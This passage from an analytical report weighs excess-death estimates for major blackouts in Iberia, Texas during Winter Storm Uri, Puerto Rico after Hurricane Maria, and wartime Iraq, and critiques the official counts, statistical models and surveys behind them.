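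### The missing excess in Portugal

Portugal lost power for about as long as Spain but had only an estimated six excess deaths over three days. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest several reasons, including a shorter outage, better backup power and a more centralised long-term care system.

The outage was long, at 605.6 minutes by the grid operator's figure. The energy regulator calculated that the average low-voltage customer lost power for 601 minutes, according to The Portugal Brief's *Each Electricity Customer Lost About 10 Hours to the 2025 Blackout* (2026).

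The blackout also disrupted Portugal's health service. Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped run the response, describe the day in *When the lights went out*. By 4:30 p.m. major hospitals were reporting dangerously low fuel for their generators. Water pumps failed in some hospitals, which had to delay or cancel dialysis. The emergency number was unreachable for a time, and Coimbra's hospitals had to take stroke patients from neighbouring areas that had shut down their scanners. The authorities decided within two hours to give hospitals, dialysis centres and patients on breathing support priority for fuel, which may have saved lives. Even so, the problems the paper describes were serious enough that some extra deaths would not be surprising.

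The simplest explanation is that Portugal is too small for the effect to show. Mainland Portugal has a little under a quarter of mainland Spain's population, so an effect of the same strength would have caused about 37 excess deaths in three days, well inside the Portuguese interval of −65 to 73. The data are therefore not good evidence that the blackout was less deadly in Portugal than in Spain, and it may be premature to look for differences between the two health systems.

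Two smaller Portuguese results need the same caution. Konstantinoudis and Riou found 25 excess deaths among men under 65 over the three days (7 to 42), and 28 fewer deaths than expected among people over 84 on the day itself (−54 to −4). Their main table contains 72 estimates, and three or four of the intervals would probably exclude zero by chance even if the blackout had no effect. Accidents could explain the deaths among younger men, but nobody can check this without data on causes of death.

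The estimates for the two countries add up to about 173 excess deaths in three days, with an interval of roughly 20 to 325 if their errors are independent. The central estimate is more than twenty times the eight deaths reported at the time.

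## Texas, February 2021: days without power in freezing cold

Much of Texas lost power in February 2021, during record-breaking cold and a pandemic. The outages lasted far longer than those in New York and Iberia, which lasted about a day or less and did not coincide with extreme weather. Many more people died in Texas, but it is harder to tell how many of them died because the power was off.

Winter Storm Uri brought temperatures as low as 6°F (−14°C) to Austin, according to Community Impact's *Texas Department of State Health Services increases death toll from winter storm* (2022). Power plants and natural gas equipment failed in the cold just as demand for heating rose. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts and lasted 70.5 hours, according to Coleman's presentation *2021 Cold Weather*.

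Cuts of this kind are supposed to rotate so that nobody goes without power for long, but the average person who lost power had an unbroken outage of 31 hours, a member of a University of Houston survey team told Texas Standard. The team surveyed adults in the 213 counties on the ERCOT grid, which hold 91.5% of the state's population. Stipes, in *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans*, reports that 69% of respondents lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours in total, and 49% lost running water, for an average of more than two days.

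*Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) also reports an average of 42 hours, based on telephone interviews with 753 households in eight Texas metropolitan areas. The two averages match partly by coincidence, because this one includes households that never lost power, while the Houston figure appears to cover only people who did. Averaged over everyone, including people who kept power, the Houston figure falls to about 29 hours. For the roughly 26.6 million people in the ERCOT counties, that is about 32 million person-days without power, compared with 47 million using the 42-hour average from the interviews. The lower total may be closer to the truth, because the interviews took place five months after the storm and at least one household reported three weeks without power.

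Grineski and colleagues estimated that Black householders went 59 hours without power and white householders 35, after adjusting for other differences between households.

### The official count of 246

The Texas Department of State Health Services published its final count on 31 December 2021. It had risen from 151 in May to 210 in July and then to 246. Insurance Journal lists the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
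|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Worsened illness, for example after missed dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Of those who died of hypothermia, 125 were 60 or older.

The department found these deaths by collecting special reporting forms, searching death certificates and following up informal reports, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*. It counted a death only when the medical examiner, physician or justice of the peace responsible for certifying it confirmed a link to the storm. Texas DSHS's *Disaster-Related Mortality Surveillance* asks these certifiers to complete the form within 24 hours of the death if possible, which leaves little time to find out whether the dead person's home had power.

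The count also doesn't separate the effects of the outage from those of the weather. The state classed 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible, Svitek reports in The Texas Tribune. Fox 7 Austin's *Statewide death count in aftermath of winter storm could take weeks* explains that the state defines a direct death as one caused by the environmental force of the disaster, and most of the 148 are probably deaths from cold. But some of these people froze because their heating had stopped. Manjula Shah, an 85-year-old in Austin, died of hypothermia, and a spreadsheet of the deaths notes that her home had no heat. Working heating would probably have prevented her death. The 22 road deaths have no obvious connection with electricity.

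The count missed other deaths altogether. A BuzzFeed News investigation published in May 2021, based partly on interviews with bereaved families, described the death of Julius Gonzales, who was 80. He drove to a dialysis appointment on 15 February and found the clinic had no power. His home had lost power too, and he and his wife could not get warm even beside an electric heater running off a generator. He died early the next morning. His death certificate lists cardiovascular disease as the cause. The county's chief medical examiner said nobody had told his investigators about the circumstances, and that he would have counted the death if they had known.

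Eula Piangenti, 89, died after about 18 hours without her oxygen supply. Her death was first recorded as heart failure, but the Galveston County medical examiner reclassified it after a reporter got in touch. Most Texas counties have no medical examiner, so elected officials, who need no medical training, certify the cause of death.

### Excess deaths in the week of the storm

The same investigation estimated excess deaths. BuzzFeed News took the weekly death totals kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and fitted a baseline to the years 2015 to 2019. The baseline combines a straight line for long-term growth with a smooth curve for the seasons. Its reporters extended it to 2021 and calculated

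excess deaths = all deaths − baseline − deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying cause.

In the week ending 20 February, an estimated 702 more people died in Texas than expected (95% interval 426 to 978). This is an increase of about a sixth over a normal February week, which has a little over 4,000 deaths.

In December 2021, BuzzFeed News repeated the calculation with more complete records and estimated 755 excess deaths (479 to 1,031). That is 53 more than its first estimate, because of late or reclassified records. Both estimates have a margin of 276 either way because they use the same baseline. That margin is about twice what chance alone would produce.

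That margin is too wide for the model to detect a smaller disaster. It showed no clear excess deaths for Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017 by the usual count. The 2021 spike is much too large for that margin to explain, and even the low end of the first interval is 180 deaths above the final official count.

Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed News, produced the higher estimate of 814. He presented it to Democratic lawmakers on the first anniversary of the blackout and called it "very, very preliminary", according to KUT's *One year later, many question the 'official' number of deaths* (2022). His slides for the event, *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*, give no interval for the estimate. It is well inside the interval around 755, so the two estimates are consistent.

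Nobody appears to have published a peer-reviewed estimate for the whole state. Grineski and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the outages for an estimate of 700 deaths, but that number is probably a rounded version of BuzzFeed News' estimate. They also describe 210 deaths as directly caused by power outage conditions, but that was the state's July 2021 count of deaths from the storm in general.

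The state health department has objected that the higher figures come from a statistical exercise, whereas its own number is a count. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* reports this objection and Karlinsky's reply that a coroner can correctly record a death as a heart attack even when a power cut caused it by stopping the person's life support.

The objection describes the two numbers accurately, but it's a poor reason to prefer the lower one. Heart disease deaths alone rose by more than 200 in the week of the storm, but the state's list contains only 25 deaths from worsened illness of any kind. Most of the people missing from the list were probably like Gonzales, whose death certificate correctly named the disease but didn't mention the cold or the loss of power. However, an excess-death estimate didn't help their families, who needed an official link between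 the individual death and the storm to claim federal help with funeral costs.

### Removing the COVID-19 deaths

Both estimates depend on subtracting deaths from COVID-19, which were numerous in early 2021. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries and the US states, estimates that Texas had 57,400 excess deaths in the year to mid-February 2021, an average of about 1,100 a week. That weekly average is higher than the estimated toll of the storm, so a moderate error in the subtraction could badly distort the result.

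Death certificates missed some of the pandemic's deaths. *Notes from the Field* (Rossen, Branum and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier CDC report that found nearly 300,000 excess deaths in the United States by early October 2020, only two thirds of them directly associated with COVID-19. Suppose Texas certified 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in the week of the storm, and these were also two thirds of the pandemic's real toll. Subtracting them would leave another 500 pandemic deaths in the total, so most of the 702 deaths would be unrelated to the storm.

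An error of this size is unlikely. Karlinsky told the lawmakers that excess deaths and certified COVID-19 deaths had been moving "in tandem" in the weeks before the storm, so subtracting one from the other left almost nothing. Then excess deaths jumped while COVID-19 deaths kept falling. Uncounted COVID-19 deaths could explain the jump only if certifiers had started missing hundreds of them in the same week that the power failed.

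Some of that may have happened. A person with COVID-19 who died at home that week, unable to reach a hospital or get a test, could have had a different cause recorded on the certificate, and the calculation would then count the death as a storm death. Two other errors would make the baseline too high and the estimate too low. Influenza barely circulated that winter, so a baseline fitted to 2015–2019 includes flu deaths that were not going to occur, and the pandemic had already killed many of the frailest Texans. Since the leftover was close to zero before the storm, these errors seem to have roughly cancelled out, but the published intervals don't account for them.

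### Did the neighbouring states show what cold alone would do?

Even if about 700 extra people died, the freeze would have killed some of them with the power on. BuzzFeed News looked for a similar spike in deaths in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma, which the storm also hit, and found none. Karlinsky concluded from the same comparison that the power outage probably caused most of the deaths in Texas.

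The power cuts that grid operators ordered lasted nearly three days in Texas, about five hours in the grid to the north, which includes Oklahoma, and just over two hours in the southern part of the grid to the east, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by FERC, the US energy regulator. The comparison also helps with the COVID-19 problem, because these states went through the same phase of the pandemic. If the subtraction had left hundreds of pandemic deaths in the Texas count, similar spikes should have appeared in the neighboring states.

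The absence of a spike in the smaller states is weaker evidence that the cold itself was harmless. Oklahoma would normally have about 800 deaths in a winter week, and chance can move that number by 55 either way. If the cold had raised deaths there by 5%, the extra 40 would not have stood out on a chart. In Texas, the same 5% would be about 200 deaths. The cold alone could therefore have caused more than a quarter of the 702 deaths without producing a visible spike in the smaller states. Combining the five states would give a sharper test, since together they have more than half the population of Texas, but BuzzFeed News charted each one separately.

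In a second comparison, a CDC team searched the news every day for deaths linked to the storm and by 2 March had found 91 in Texas and one in Oklahoma (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023, *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States*). Texas has about seven times as many people as Oklahoma, so population explains only a small part of the difference. But news reports are an uncertain measure. The team had found fewer than half of the deaths that Texas eventually confirmed, and reporters were probably looking harder in Texas because its blackout was famous.

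The states also differed in ways other than electricity supply, and BuzzFeed News did not match them for how cold it got. Oklahomans are more used to hard winters than people in Houston, and their houses are probably better suited to them, so the same freeze might have killed more people in Texas even with the heating on. Texan buildings also needed a lot of power to stay warm. Homes and businesses usually account for 50% to 74% of the daily peak in demand, but their share reached 83% during the storm, according to *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024). Heavy reliance on electric heating would make a power cut more dangerous in Texas than in places where homes are heated in other ways, though a gas furnace usually needs electricity for its fan.

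A comparison within Texas would avoid some of these problems. In Harris County, which includes most of Houston, 91% of residents lost power, compared with 64% in the other ERCOT counties, according to the University of Houston (2021). Houston is also usually warmer than Dallas, so cold would be unlikely to explain a larger rise in deaths in Harris County than further north. Texas counties outside the ERCOT grid could serve as another comparison group. Nobody seems to have published either analysis.

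Karlinsky is probably right that the outages caused most of the excess deaths. If cold alone accounted for about 200 deaths, roughly 500 of the 702 would be due to the loss of power and of the services that failed with it, including water. That split is a guess because it depends on the assumed 5%.

### Nursing homes with and without power

Two peer-reviewed studies from April 2025 examined nursing homes, whose residents are among the people most likely to die in a blackout.

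*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared nursing homes within Texas. It followed 45,439 long-stay residents in 1,174 homes, 231 of which had reported losing power or water. Because all the homes were in the same state and the same storm, this study comes closer to isolating the effect of the outages than the comparison of states does.

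They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much the death rate changed in each group of homes, because the two groups might already have differed before the storm. The period before was the four weeks up to 13 February, and the period after ran from 28 February to 27 March, leaving out the week of the storm and the week after it.

Weekly mortality fell in both groups, mainly because COVID-19 vaccines had arrived. It fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes without outages and by only 0.15 points in homes with them:

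−0.15 − (−0.28) = 0.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23).

Downer told Courier Texas that this amounts to 11 or 12 excess deaths (*New Texas energy package could help older adults in long-term care facilities*). That figure is 0.13% of the 8,521 residents in the affected homes and appears to cover one week. Over the four weeks compared, the total would be about 40, with an interval of roughly 10 to 75.

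Downer and colleagues assumed that without the outages, mortality would have fallen equally in both groups. They compared the two groups' trends before the storm and found no significant difference, but they had no data on COVID-19 or influenza in each home. Part of the 0.13 points also seems to come from the weeks before the storm, when mortality was somewhat lower in the homes that later had outages than in the others. If the other homes had been recovering from worse COVID-19 outbreaks, their mortality would have fallen further for reasons unrelated to electricity.

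The results for separate kinds of outage are also hard to interpret. Homes that lost both power and water had a significant increase of 0.60 points, though the interval was very wide (0.04 to 1.16). Homes that lost only power or only water had no significant increase. Homes reported their outages voluntarily and did not say how long they lasted, so a home that ran on its generator for an hour counts the same as one that went cold for two days. Some homes in the comparison group probably had outages too, which would make the estimated effect too small.

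*Association of Texas Nursing Home Non-COVID-19 Mortality Following Winter Storm Uri* (Frochen, Saliba and Dobalian, 2025) covers the weeks that Downer and colleagues left out. It models nursing home deaths from causes other than COVID-19 with a curve that could change direction when the storm arrived, and compares Texas with all other states. In Texas, these deaths rose by 20% in the first seven days. Overall, Texan homes had lower mortality than homes in other states, but the gap narrowed by 19% directly after the storm.

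The 20% rise is close to the statewide increase of about a sixth and supports that estimate. Nursing homes were testing residents regularly by early 2021, so they could probably separate COVID-19 deaths from others more reliably than was possible from the death certificates of people who died at home.

It is less clear that the homes' own outages caused the rise. Alexandra Holland, one of Downer's co-authors, told Courier Texas that mortality in homes that lost power did not diverge from mortality in homes that kept it until about three weeks after the storm. If so, the rise in the first week must have affected both groups. Cold may be part of the explanation, but even a home with a working generator depends on outside services. Visits by doctors and other clinicians fell by nearly half in the week of the storm, whether or not a home had reported an outage. Downer and colleagues attribute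 this mainly to dangerous roads. Ambulances were also struggling to answer every call. Comparing the two groups cannot detect harm that reached both, so it may miss much of the harm a widespread blackout causes.

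## Puerto Rico, 2017: months without power after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico, a US territory, on 20 September 2017. It destroyed the electricity grid and left the whole island of about 3.3 million people without power. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* calls the blackout the longest in US history, and *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days. The best-known death tolls range from an official count of 64 to a survey estimate of 4,645.

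The same survey is the best source on how long people went without services. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage in the 102 days from the hurricane to the end of the year. In the most remote areas, 83% of households had no electricity for the entire period. Many households still had none when interviewed in early 2018, so the 84-day average understates the full length of the outage.

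Eighty-four days without power for about 3.2 million people comes to roughly 270 million person-days by the end of 2017, more than eight times the total for Texas. NASA reports that Puerto Ricans lost 3.9 billion hours of electricity in six months. That is only about 160 million person-days if each hour counts one person, but much more if each hour counts a household.

It is also unclear when the blackout ended. On 31 May 2018, the power company said that fewer than 1% of its customers lacked power, but *Assessment of electrical and infrastructure recovery in Puerto Rico following hurricane Maria* (2018) estimated from satellite images of night-time lights that about 14% of people had no power. The satellite figure is probably too high, because places also look darker when people have moved away.

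### The official count of 64

In Puerto Rico, the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every death from a disaster. This required bringing the body to San Juan, the capital, or sending a medical examiner to the body. *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* (Rivera and Rolke, 2019) cites reports that bodies piled up in the morgues and that hundreds were cremated without a proper examination.

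Doctors also rarely mentioned the hurricane on death certificates. A team from George Washington University interviewed 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths, and found that most doctors had no formal training in completing the certificates. Some were reluctant to link a death to the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or they feared legal liability. The university's report, *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, concludes that the 64 deaths were essentially caused by the storm's physical force, such as drownings and collapsed buildings.

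The government stopped sharing death data in December 2017, and a judge ordered it to release the data in June 2018. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) points out that the government then raised its figure to 1,427 with little explanation. That figure is the number of deaths registered from September to December 2017 minus the average for the same months in 2013 to 2016. The official toll later became 2,975, the estimate the governor had commissioned from the George Washington University team.

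### How 38 deaths became 4,645

Kishore and colleagues wanted an estimate that didn't depend on death certificates. In January and February 2018, their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households across the island and asked who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 18 had died before the hurricane and 38 between the hurricane and the end of the year. Leaving out the 18 earlier deaths, the death rate after the hurricane was

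38 deaths ÷ (9,504 people × 102/365 years) = 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

The official rate for the same part of 2016 was 8.8, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Chan School study estimates significant death toll in Puerto Rico*. Applying the difference to the island gives

(14.3 − 8.8) per 1,000 × 3.03 million people × 102/365 years ≈ 4,650 excess deaths,

which matches the published 4,645 apart from rounding. The paper says that it used the official 2016 population, but the published total fits the survey's own estimate of 3.03 million people. The official figure of 3.4 million would have given about 5,200 deaths.

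At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died in those 102 days. The estimate therefore depends on about 15 extra deaths, each representing about 320 deaths on the island. A count of 38 can vary by 12 either way by chance, which is why the 95% interval is so wide, from 793 to 8,498.

The survey also missed the deaths of people who lived alone, because nobody was left to answer the door. Kishore and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people living alone had died at the 2016 rate, which raised the estimate to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889).

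A bigger problem is that respondents reported only 18 deaths between January and 19 September, before the hurricane, when the official death rate implies about 57 for the sample. Kane raised this in a letter to the journal, and *Detailed Discussion* reproduces both the letter and the survey team's reply. The team said that it had not used the pre-hurricane deaths in any estimate, and that adjusting for household size and people living alone raised the pre-hurricane rate to a plausible 7.7 per 1,000.

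The same adjustment raises the rate after the hurricane to 18.2 per 1,000. Kane writes that this would imply about 30,000 excess deaths, but that is roughly the figure for a whole year. For the 102 days it would be about 9,000, still far more than the death registrations can support. Some families may have remembered deaths from earlier in the year as happening after the storm, though Kishore and colleagues considered memory errors unlikely for something as important as a death in the household.

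Even the unadjusted estimate is hard to reconcile with the registrations. The survey's rate implies about 12,100 deaths in the 102 days, but the authorities registered only about 9,900. Registration slowed after the hurricane, taking 17 days on average instead of 12, but there is no sign that more than 2,000 deaths went unrecorded. The registrations fall within the survey's interval, so the two sources don't strictly contradict each other, but the survey's central estimate turned out to be far too high. Spagat and van Weezel see this as a rare test of the surveys that researchers use to estimate deaths in wars, because reliable records became available afterwards.

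### Counting registered deaths

Death registrations cover the whole island, so the totals are not extrapolated from a sample. Puerto Rico had 5,968 deaths in September and October 2017, which is 1,118 more than the 2010 to 2016 average of 4,850 for those months.

Spagat and van Weezel fitted a model to the monthly totals for 2010 to 2016 and estimated 910 excess deaths in September and October (440 to 1,390). Their figure is lower than the simple difference, perhaps because in their model one unusual month tends to be followed by another, so a very high September raises the number of deaths expected in October. As a check, they applied the model to February through August 2017, before the hurricane, and found nothing close to the later spike. January, however, had 302 more deaths than average, which shows how much winter deaths can vary without a hurricane.

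Santos-Lozada and Howard also used monthly totals. They estimated 1,139 excess deaths from 20 September to December, according to Science News' *Hurricane Maria’s death toll in Puerto Rico topped 1,100*. The estimate is conservative because they subtracted the top of each month's expected range of deaths instead of the middle.

Rivera and Rolke used daily counts and two models. The simpler one takes the average number of deaths per day between 1 May and 19 September 2017 as the baseline:

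excess deaths = n × (y/n − x/m),

where y is the number of deaths in the n days after the hurricane and x the number in the m days before it. This gave 1,453 excess deaths by the end of November. It needs very little data, but it ignores the usual winter rise in deaths, so they stopped it before December. Their fuller model allows for the season, the trend over the years and changes in the population. It gave 1,318 excess deaths by the end of December (1,069 to 1,568).

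In the fuller model, the death rate was 52% above normal in the last 11 days of September, 27% above in October, 15% in November and 6% in December.

Estimates of deaths in the first six weeks, up to the end of October, differ little. They range from 910 to 1,271, and the highest is George Washington University's. The estimates differ mainly on later deaths and on how to account for people who had left the island.

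### Removing people who left from the baseline

George Washington University's team used flight data and a survey of air travellers to estimate that Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8%, from 3.33 million in mid-September to 3.05 million in mid-February. Fewer deaths would be expected in a smaller population even without a disaster, so a baseline that uses the old population is too high and undercounts the deaths that the disaster caused.

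The team calculated expected deaths from September to February in two ways. It expected 15,417 deaths if the population followed the census estimates, and 13,633 after removing the people who had left. The authorities registered 16,608 deaths, so the excess was either 1,191 (836 to 1,544) or 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290). The team reported both results in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, the journal version of the study, and preferred the higher one. The intervals don't overlap because each covers only the uncertainty under its own assumptions about the population.

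Correcting the baseline for people who had left matters more in the later months. The table compares registered deaths with the 2010 to 2016 average for the same months and with the team's corrected baseline.

| Period | Registered deaths | Excess over 2010–2016 average | Excess over corrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October | 5,921 | 1,071 | 1,271 |
| November–December | 5,454 | 376 | 827 |
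| January–February | 5,233 | 283 | 877 |
| All six months | 16,608 | 1,730 | 2,975 |

Removing people who left is right in principle, but this correction looks too large. It removed 7% of the population but 12% of the expected deaths. Howard and Santos-Lozada calculated in *Derivation of Rate Ratios* that this would be accurate only if the people who left would have died, without the hurricane, at a rate 58% higher than the population as a whole. Their death rate would probably have been lower than average, because the median age of those who left and did not return was 25 in the household survey, compared with 50 for everyone else, although some sick people left to get treatment.

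If the people who left had an average death rate, the correction would add about 1,130 deaths to the 1,191, for a total of about 2,300; if their death rate was lower, the total would be smaller. The number of people who left is also uncertain. Rivera and Rolke's flight data show a net loss of about 146,000 people by the end of January, while the university's correction removes about 241,000 by mid-February.

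Rivera and Rolke's own estimate has the opposite problem. They accounted for people leaving when they estimated the rise in the death rate, but in the last step they subtracted the deaths expected if nobody had left. In December, the death rate was 6% above normal and the population about 6% below it, so the estimated excess for that month was close to zero. *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria* (Lugo and Rivera, 2023) changed this step. Its estimates for separate causes of death add up to about 1,580 by the end of December and 2,300 by the end of March. These totals may be slightly high, because the new formula applies the raised death rate to everyone, including people who had left.

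Other estimates also vary with the baseline. Econbrowser's *A Time Series Approach to Estimating Excess Mortality Rates in Puerto Rico* (2018) estimated 1,926 excess deaths up to March without a population correction and 2,251 with one. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,650 more deaths between 13 September and 31 March than in the same period a year earlier. That figure is probably too low, because the comparison doesn't account for people leaving Puerto Rico and the earlier period includes the unusually deadly January of 2017.

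Some people who left may have died on the US mainland because of the hurricane, and Puerto Rico's death registrations would miss them. Medical Xpress (2022) reports an estimate by Bobonis, Miloucheva and Marazzi of 514 additional deaths among people of Puerto Rican origin on the mainland between October 2017 and March 2018, a 3.7% increase in their death rate. The method, an interrupted time series, compares death rates before and after an event (Bobonis 2022, *Mortality of Puerto Ricans in the USA post Hurricane Maria*). It can't show how many of the 514 had recently arrived, and older or sicker newcomers could raise the death rate even if the hurricane had not harmed them.

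### How long did the excess last?

Rivera and Rolke found no detectable excess deaths in January or February 2018, but noted that the hurricane could still have been causing deaths at a rate too low for their model to detect. George Washington University's team found excess deaths through February, when its study ended. By then, the risk of death was close to normal for most age groups but still raised for men over 65 and people in the poorest municipalities.

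The longest follow-up, an analysis of daily deaths up to the end of May 2018, found that the death rate did not return to normal until about 15 April, almost seven months after the hurricane. It used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had left, and put the excess at 3,433 deaths (3,189 to 3,676). Cowan and colleagues cite a review that also put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 after accounting for departures, so the university's 2,975 is not an isolated result. But the daily analysis also assumes that people who left had an average death rate, which would make its total too high if they were mostly young.

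The winter deaths are the least certain. About 30% of the university's 2,975 excess deaths fall in January and February, when the number of deaths normally varies a lot. Lugo and Rivera estimate 195 excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza by the end of March, and caution that those between November and January may be seasonal. They also find longer-lasting rises in deaths from heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. A bad flu season would explain these less easily, although flu can also kill people with heart disease.

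### Which estimate to use

The estimate of about 1,100 deaths in the first six weeks is well supported and varies little with the method used. For the six months to the end of February, a range of 2,000 to 3,000 is reasonable. The official toll of 2,975 is near the top of that range because the correction for people leaving the island was probably too large. The university's uncorrected figure of 1,191 is too low to use here, because it compares deaths on the island after many people had left with the number expected if they had stayed.

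The household survey is still the best source on lost services and disrupted medical care, because those findings draw on answers from thousands of households. Its death estimate is based on too few deaths to be useful now that better records exist. The monthly increases in the death rate are safer than the total deaths for comparing Maria with other disasters, because they depend less on how many people left the island and when each study ended. As in Texas, families seeking federal aid still need an official finding on the individual death.

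### Power loss or storm damage?

All of these figures include deaths from wind, floods, blocked roads and a weak health system as well as from the loss of power. The force of the storm explains only a small part of the deaths, because heavy wind and rain lasted a little over a day and two thirds of Rivera and Rolke's 1,318 excess deaths came after September. Lugo and Rivera found significant increases in deaths from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis and kidney failure, but not in deaths from falls or traffic accidents. In the household survey, families blamed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane on delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly one in ten directly on the hurricane.

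The effects of losing electricity are much harder to separate from the effects of losing other services. A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again, and 20 of 51 wastewater treatment plants were out of service. Some of these failures would probably have happened in any blackout that long, since pumps and hospitals need electricity. Others came from flooding or broken equipment, and damaged roads would have kept some patients from reaching a hospital even if it had power.

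A useful study would test whether more people died in places that waited longer for electricity. Researchers have satellite records of when the lights came back and counts of deaths by municipality, but nobody appears to have published an analysis linking the two.

The household survey by Kishore and colleagues comes closest to testing whether longer outages caused more deaths. It divided the island into eight groups by travel time to the nearest city. More remote places had much longer outages but not clearly higher death rates, and people's reports of deaths among their neighbours showed no clear pattern either. This is weak evidence that longer outages were harmless. The survey recorded only 38 deaths, an average of about five per group, so even a doubling of the death rate could have gone unnoticed. Remote places were also harder to reach by road, so even if their death rates had been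 higher, it would have been difficult to attribute the difference to the outages.

Comparing maps does not settle whether longer outages killed more people either. The longest outages were in rural municipalities and in the north and east, while George Washington University's team found the largest increases in deaths in the northeast and, to a lesser extent, the southwest. The northeast fits the idea, but the hurricane came ashore in the southeast, so storm damage may also have been worse in the east. The team's map did not adjust for age differences between municipalities.

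Poverty also makes the comparison harder to interpret. In many cities, poor residents waited longest for power, according to *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. They may also have had worse health and less money for generators or fuel. A higher death rate in their neighbourhoods could come from the longer outage, from disadvantages they already had, or from both.

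Cowan and colleagues found that neighbourhoods with more old people, more blocks of flats and more households without a car were more likely to have high death rates from chronic disease after the hurricane. Blocks of flats are mostly in dense areas, and NASA reports that suburbs often got power back later than city centres. Some of these neighbourhoods may therefore have had shorter outages than average but more deaths. Age explains part of this, since many flats in Puerto Rico house older people. Many of the neighbourhoods also had high death rates before Maria.

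Florida provides a better comparison, because Hurricane Irma struck it the same month and left some nursing homes with power and others without. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) followed 54,095 nursing home residents, more than half of whom lost power. Those who lost power had higher odds of dying within 7 days and within 30 days of the storm. As in the Texas nursing home study, all the homes went through the same storm, so this is fairly good evidence that losing power itself kills people. It isn't conclusive, because the homes that lost power may also have had stronger winds.

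The condition of the health system and the grid before the storm probably mattered too. The analysis that tracked daily deaths after Maria found no lasting rise in deaths across Florida after Irma, or in New Jersey after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In Puerto Rico, however, deaths stayed above normal for 106 days after Hurricane Georges in 1998, with an estimated 1,427 excess deaths, although Georges was less destructive than Maria. An outage of the same length might kill fewer people in a place with stronger hospitals and faster outside help.

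Most of the excess deaths after Maria were probably due to the loss of power and the services that failed with it, given how late the deaths came and what people died of. No study supports a more exact share. In judging what a cyberattack might do, 2,000 to 3,000 deaths in six months is best treated as an upper limit on the deaths caused by the loss of power in Puerto Rico. The evidence doesn't establish a lower limit.

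## Iraq, 1991, and Ukraine since 2022: power systems destroyed in war

In Iraq in 1991 and in Ukraine since 2022, an enemy set out to disable the electricity supply, as a cyberattacker would. The estimates for Iraq are tens of thousands of deaths in less than a year, far more than for any other blackout described so far. Most of those deaths were of young children, whereas most people who died in the other blackouts were old. But Iraq also went through a war, two uprisings and economic sanctions within the same few months, and later evidence has cast doubt on the estimates.

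### From bombed power stations to contaminated water

The war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait began in mid-January 1991 and lasted 43 days. *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance* (Zaidi, 1994) reports that by the end, Iraq could generate less than 300 megawatts, about 4% of its pre-war capacity. Engineers had restored almost 3,500 megawatts by August. This was 37% of capacity according to Zaidi, but Iraq had never needed all its capacity. *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (International Study Team, 1991), by 87 researchers who visited in August and September, puts the restored output at 68% of peak demand in 1990.

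If the share of Iraq's 18 million people without power roughly matched the shortfall from peak demand, and the recovery was steady, Iraq had accumulated nearly 3 billion person-days without power by the end of August, about ten times Puerto Rico's total by the end of 2017. The Iraqi estimate is probably too high, because rationing gave many people some power every day. A visiting medical delegation quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Objects Attacked* reported that in May most major cities had electricity for 18 to 20 hours a day, but Karbala had it for only a few hours.

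All of Iraq's water treatment plants ran on electricity. About three quarters had diesel generators, but fuel and spare parts were scarce and many maintenance workers could not get to work. In March, the World Health Organization put Baghdad's water supply at 5% of its pre-war level. Much of the remaining water was poorly treated, because bombing had also destroyed factories that made chlorine and the other main purifying chemical.

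The sewage system also depended on pumps. When the pumps stopped, sewage backed up into houses and streets, and cities discharged it untreated into rivers from which some people were now taking their drinking water. It also got into the water mains through breaks in the pipes. The International Study Team collected drinking water from 158 randomly chosen households across the country and found gross contamination with coliform bacteria, a sign of sewage, in 106 of them.

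Sick children then reached hospitals that lacked power, clean water and drugs. According to Human Rights Watch, the director of a hospital in a poor suburb of Baghdad told the delegation in May that about 20 children a day were dying there of severe gastroenteritis.

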